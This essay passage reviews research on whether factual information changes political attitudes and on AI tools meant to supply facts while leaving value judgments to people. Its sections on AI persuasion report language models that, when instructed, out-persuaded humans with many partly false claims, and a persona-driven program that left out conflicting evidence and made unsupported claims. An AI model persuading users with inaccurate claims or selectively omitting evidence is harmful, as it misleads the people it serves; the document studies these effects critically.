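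In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) suspect something similar. They gave Americans correct information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare and again found only a muted effect, which they connect with motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts". For example, a person who complained about the cost of welfare might switch to complaining about crime after learning that the welfare figures are lower than he thought.

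But changing the subject doesn't prove that the original reason was insincere. The villager who feared the power line's fields, for example, had a separate objection to the seizure of farmland. A group can tell the difference more easily if people list all their reasons at the start. Someone whose next reason was already on the list has lost one of several arguments, while someone who keeps producing unlisted reasons is probably defending a conclusion they had already reached.

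A study can also find no effect because opposite changes cancel out in the average, as they did in Barron and colleagues' whole sample, or because it is too small to detect a modest effect.

### Facts that did change people's views

One way to test whether a fact was irrelevant is to try a more relevant one. In *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants*, Grigorieff and colleagues contrast their results with the earlier failures, which had corrected only beliefs about the number of immigrants. They gave half of their American participants five statistics, including how many immigrants were unemployed and how many were in prison. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration* (2020) reports that these participants became more supportive of legal immigrants. For instance, they were less likely to say that immigrants had brought the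 country more disadvantages than advantages over the previous ten years.

That is partly a factual judgment, so it is not surprising that facts about unemployment and crime affected it. Whether the country should admit more people is a further question. Because participants received all five statistics together, the experiment can't show which ones mattered.

The working-paper version of *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* describes Haaland and Roth (2020) as a notable exception to the null results. They showed Americans research that had found no harm to local workers from immigration, and people who saw it became more supportive of admitting immigrants. The research contradicted the factual premise of objections based on jobs or wages.

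A third kind of fact concerns the policy itself. Kustov and Landgrave (2023) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because the information was irrelevant. *Informing Voters About Immigration Policy Fosters Pro-immigration Views* reports that telling Americans how hard it is to immigrate legally increased support for more open policies. Many people presumably believe that anyone who follows the rules can get in. If that is false, "they should come legally" is a weaker argument for keeping the rules as they are.

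These experiments suggest that facts can change policy views when they correspond to people's reasons. But researchers tried many facts before they found some that worked, and journals are more likely to publish successes. The Rovelo experiment also complicates this conclusion, because correcting people's beliefs about the cost of welfare had little effect, even though that cost is one of the most common reasons people give for opposing immigration.

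### What people say would change their minds

Cohen's method of questioning relies on people knowing which facts their views depend on. Lilley and Wheaton tested this with 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including climate change, gun control and taxes on the rich.

Each participant considered five of the issues. On each one, participants first guessed a relevant figure, such as how many of the last 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record. Chance then decided what happened next:

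- The control group gave their opinion on a related question, such as whether the government should take strong action on the climate.
- The information group learned the true figure, which was 19 for the climate question, and then gave their opinion.
- The hypothetical group saw three possible figures, including the true one, without learning which was true. They said what their opinion would be in each case.

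People in the hypothetical group said the true figure would change their opinions noticeably. But the opinions of people who actually received it were statistically indistinguishable from those of the control group. The gap between predicted and actual change was largest when the figure was unwelcome to the person's political side.

The design handles differences in starting beliefs well. A person who distrusts NASA, or who thinks the figure is irrelevant, can say in the hypothetical condition that the figure wouldn't change her mind. Lilley and Wheaton count her as biased only if she says it would change her mind and then it doesn't.

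The hypothetical condition may still have exaggerated how open-minded people are, because seeing three different figures in a row suggests that one's answers ought to vary. Some of the figures were also weak reasons to change one's opinion. One was that 26.4% of the people shot dead by American police over a five-year period were black, which by itself gives little reason to support or oppose cutting police budgets. The gap was statistically significant on five of the nine issues when the researchers analysed each separately.

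The researchers also tested a remedy. At the end of the survey, people in the hypothetical group learned the true figure and gave their real opinions. On the question they had already answered hypothetically, their opinions mostly matched their earlier answers. But on a closely related question they had not answered in advance, the gap was almost as large as before. For example, someone might change her opinion on whether the climate is changing, as she had said she would, but not on whether the government should act. A week later, the gap had partly returned even on the original question.

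The village could use this by asking each council member, before the study's results arrive, how she would vote on burying the cable if the study found that the farms would survive. The question has to be about the vote itself, because a promise to "take the study seriously" would probably have no effect. The council should also write down the answers and vote soon after it gets the results.

### Deliberative polls

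Most of these experiments gave people a sentence or two on a screen. A deliberative poll, a format the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, gives participants much more to consider. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then meet for a day or more to discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts with different views. At the end they answer the same survey again.

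In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues held a deliberative poll called America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. Beforehand, 79% of participating Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before they could apply to live in the United States. Afterwards, 40% did. Hopkins and colleagues had found no reliable change in people's views when they told them how many immigrants there were.

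The comparison is not quite fair, because the questions were different and the participants had agreed to spend several days on politics. It also can't show what changed their minds. They had read the briefing, listened to experts, and talked to people they would not normally meet, perhaps including some whose families the policy would affect. They may have learned new facts, started to care about different things, or both. It is also unclear why opinions changed in the Scottish wind-farm juries.

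*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that separated some of these influences within a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed two local issues, whether to expand the airport and whether neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss taxes first. Halfway through, they could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had not, though all of them had agreed to attend and received the same materials.

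The formal discussions changed opinions about revenue sharing considerably but opinions about the airport only slightly. The airport was already a prominent local controversy, while few people had thought much about revenue sharing. So discussion can change opinions beyond what the briefing does, at least on a question where people have not yet made up their minds. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of information and discussion, because people also learn facts from one another and from the experts they question at the event.

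Researchers could use the same design to compare separate and mixed formats, a trial that is probably too expensive to run with citizens' juries. Organisers could randomly assign small groups to question the experts before discussing what matters to them, to do the reverse, or to mix the two throughout. An event with 500 people would have about 40 groups of a dozen. Researchers could then check whether the groups that began with the facts agreed more about them, and whether their members were more likely to change their votes when a fact they had relied on turned out to be false.

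## AI systems that supply the facts and leave the values to people

Deliberative polls bring in experts, but people make most moral choices with no expert to ask. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed software that would gather the relevant facts and tell a user which option best fits the values she has stated. Their simplest example is someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin end up.

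They modelled the adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-ethical fact and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the adviser's verdicts are conditional, such as "if you want to reduce animal suffering, you ought to go to this restaurant". This suits the separation rule, because someone who doesn't share the aim can still accept the conditional. But the adviser also combines the facts it supplies with the user's values, a step that Adelman, in his lessons from the Denver study, counted as a separate kind of judgment.

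### Choosing a box of eggs

Giubilini and Savulescu also mention a shopper looking for genuinely free-range eggs. In an invented version of this case, she tells the adviser only that she cares about animal welfare, and the shop sells three kinds of eggs.

| | Do the hens go outdoors? | Hens that die each year | Male chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | Yes | 10% | Killed at hatching |
| Box B | No | 5% | Killed at hatching |
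| Box C | No | 8% | Reared, according to the producer |

The shopper has stated one value, but the program needs three more value judgments before it can answer. First, it has to interpret "animal welfare". If that means living naturally, box A is best, but if it means staying alive and healthy, box B is. Second, it has to select evidence. Box C can win only if the male chicks count as well as the laying hens, and the shopper didn't mention them. Third, it has to set a threshold for how likely a claim must be before it affects the recommendation. Suppose the only evidence that box C's producer rears the chicks is its own website, and the program puts the chance that this is true at 70%. Whether that is enough to recommend box C depends on whether it would be worse to pay for a false promise or to pass over a true one.

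Giubilini and Savulescu's partial solution is for the program to ask the user what she thinks is right in various situations, store her answers, and rank several options instead of naming one. It could easily ask the shopper whether she cares more about fresh air or survival. But she may never have thought about male chicks, much as the MBA students overlooked objectives that they later recognised on a list. The program must then either direct her attention to the subject or leave out something she might care about.

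Giubilini and Savulescu accept that advisers would gather different facts for people with different values. That is reasonable for someone buying eggs, but it would be a drawback for a citizens' panel, because its members would arrive with separate bodies of evidence. The separation rule was meant partly to let people like Anna and Ben, who disagree about values, use the same evidence.

The proposal also leaves some of the values to experts. Moral experts would build in basic limits, such as not advising anyone to kill or steal. They could also design a Catholic or a utilitarian version for people who want to follow a moral outlook but don't know what it requires. A person who chooses the Catholic version would rely on experts for her detailed values as well as her facts.

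### A program that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, make two objections. The first is that the user is too passive. Once she has stated her values, she only has to accept or reject the advice. She doesn't need to understand how it follows from her values, so if the program stopped working, she might choose no better than she did before using it. The second is that the program recommends whatever fits her values without encouraging her to question them.

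Giubilini and Savulescu had partly anticipated the second objection. They pointed out that surprising advice can make people reconsider their principles. A utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away most of her income may decide that she isn't a utilitarian after all. But this happens only when the advice is surprising, so a recommendation to buy box B probably won't make anyone rethink her values.

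In Lara and Deckers's alternative, the user proposes an answer first and makes the final decision. In between, the program questions her reasoning, much as Socrates questioned people in Plato's dialogues. It would have six functions:

- check whether her factual premises have evidence behind them;
- point out words with more than one meaning;
- find errors of logic and inconsistencies;
- compare her view with common opinion and with debates in ethics;
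- warn her if she is too tired or hungry to think well;
- advise her on how to carry out her decision.

Suppose the shopper says she will buy box A because free-range hens have better lives. The program might ask what she means by "better" and whether she knows how many of the hens die. She would then have to make the judgment that the original adviser might have made for her without telling her. This design still labels the premises but gives up the division of labour, since the program examines her values as well as her facts.

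Its questions can also influence her. One of Lara and Deckers's examples, "Do you know that this is not a common value?", has a factual answer but puts pressure on her to conform. They also expect people to find the program more persuasive than human advisers, partly because people trust machines with a good record. But a good record on facts is no evidence that the program's objections to someone's values are any good. Lara and Deckers say that its values can't be better than people's.

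In the later paper *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) argues that AI would improve people morally more than human teaching does only if it aimed to help them decide reflectively for themselves. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype with a similar purpose. It shows users where their moral commitments diverge from a coherent opposing view, without assuming that the two sides should agree. The paper acknowledges that researchers still need to test whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values.

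### Whether facts can steer a decision

A program confined to facts can still steer people. Facts alone don't imply a conclusion about what to do, but listeners combine them with values they already have. Someone who knows a listener's values can therefore choose accurate facts that lead her to the conclusion he wants, as the mine owners and the union could with their evidence packs.

Two sets of experiments show how persuasive factual claims can be. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a total of 707 political issues with language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a fixed position, using one of eight strategies. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

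Models told to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points. Models told to use moral reframing, or presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, shifted opinion less than either. So at least with these prompts, factual claims were more persuasive than appeals to values.

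The researchers used another model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its ratings mostly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

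Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with people. In four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. The first three experiments measured changes in political opinion:

| Persuader | Points gained, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
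| The best performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims they heard had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

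But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The limit made the AI's messages shorter and slower as well as less dense, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% rise, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five. They did as well as the restricted AI while making fewer than half as many claims.

In the fourth experiment, the AI used concrete facts about what donations achieve to try to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But the AI's effect in the political conversations mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

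These results look very different from those of the studies in which correcting people's beliefs about the number of immigrants barely changed their views. One explanation the 2026 paper suggests is that a longer list of claims is more likely to include one that matters to the listener.

Neither set of experiments tests the separation rule. The researchers told the models which side to take, and the models could use values even when instructed to concentrate on facts. Many of the claims were false, so the effects don't come only from selecting true ones. Some participants may also have changed their minds for good reasons, because they learned something relevant. The experiments still give strong reason to doubt that banning value judgments would stop a program from steering people, but they don't show how much a program with no assigned side would steer them.

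### Programs that separate evidence from interpretation

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses using AI in groups as an "expert on tap" that would answer factual questions from the web or from material that people had checked in advance. It also suggests that participants could challenge one another's factual claims in a "side-deliberation" with the AI's help, but warns that such help could become a way of "cooking the books" by silencing minority views. Material checked in advance seems safer for a panel because the opposing sides can inspect it before anyone asks a question.

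Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026, *EJAI*) built a system that comes closer to a division of labour. It helps residents prepare for public meetings about proposed data centres by finding and citing evidence and identifying what is missing, but it leaves the recommendation to them. Two characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, interpret the same evidence according to different priorities. A table then summarises the evidence, both interpretations and the missing information.

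In a test with 21 questions, the evidence supported 126 of the program's 128 factual claims, or 116 according to a stricter AI judge. The program acknowledged missing evidence in 32 of 33 cases. But giving a character priorities affected the facts it reported. One character, an executive, covered only 23 of 27 points when it spoke alone, leaving out evidence that conflicted with its priorities, while the program without a character covered all 27. When both characters spoke, they covered 26 or 27, depending on who went first. The executive also made claims that the sources did not support, such as that data centres use recycled water for cooling.

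Fifteen people then tried three tools: EJAI, an ordinary chatbot with access to documents, and a map with no AI. By the researchers' count, participants checked a claim 21 times with EJAI, 12 times with the chatbot and 5 times with the map. They weighed trade-offs only 8 times with EJAI, compared with 11 times with each alternative. This may mean that EJAI helped people more with the facts than with the values, but the sample is too small to tell. EJAI also differed from the chatbot in several ways at once, so the study can't show which feature made people check more.

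*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) labels premises much more finely. Its system, PEEL, uses several language models to extract arguments from text and classify each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation. It then compares two arguments and looks for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled all the others.

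The researchers applied PEEL to interviews about the risks of AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs. The analysis showed that they disagreed about two causal questions, including whether the labour market would recover without government help, and two evaluative ones, including whether the change was worth the loss of stability. In another pair, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman accepted evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness but doubted that such companionship was the good the researchers meant to measure, a doubt that further surveys of lonely people would not settle.

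Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. PEEL fills these gaps by assuming that each speaker's argument is coherent. A facilitator could more safely ask the speaker, because a plausible value premise may not be the one the speaker holds. Koçak and colleagues checked a sample of the arguments against human coders but did not use the system in a live deliberation.

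Neither PEEL nor EJAI tests whether separating facts from values leads to better decisions. Such a test would compare a program confined to facts with an otherwise identical one that also argues about values, and there seems to be no such research yet.

### What a debate judge can check

AI debate is another way to examine a program's claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds about whether a factual claim was true, citing sources, while a human judge questioned them. For comparison, a single AI consultant argued for an assigned answer. The judges gave a verdict before and after each exchange. Because the claims were factual, the researchers could check these verdicts against the evidence.

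Disputes about values are harder to judge than disputes about facts. Suppose one AI claims that a nuclear plant would cause two cancers a year. Its opponent can challenge the estimated dose, the number of people exposed or the risk per unit of radiation. A judge who knows no epidemiology can still look up how many people live near the plant. If the first AI used twice the actual population, the judge has a good reason to reject its estimate, however eloquently it argued.

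Now suppose the AI claims that the electricity justifies two cancers a year. It might argue that the region accepts more deaths than that from road traffic. The judge can check the traffic figures, but the opponent may reply that drivers choose their risk and the plant's neighbours don't. The dispute is then over whether an imposed risk is worse than a chosen one, and the judge can't check that against any measurement or public record. She can check whether each side applies its principle consistently, or survey the neighbours on whether they accept it, but neither would establish that the principle is right. This is a problem even if there are moral truths, because people have no agreed way to find out what they are.

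If the judge decides anyway, the winner may be whichever AI argues more persuasively or happens to share her values. It would be better for her to rule only on the factual sub-claims and leave the disputed value premises to the people who have to make the decision. The AIs would have to separate the facts from the values in any mixed claim before she ruled. Otherwise she might check the death rates and reject the claim that free-range hens have better lives, even though the shopper mainly cared about whether they went outdoors.
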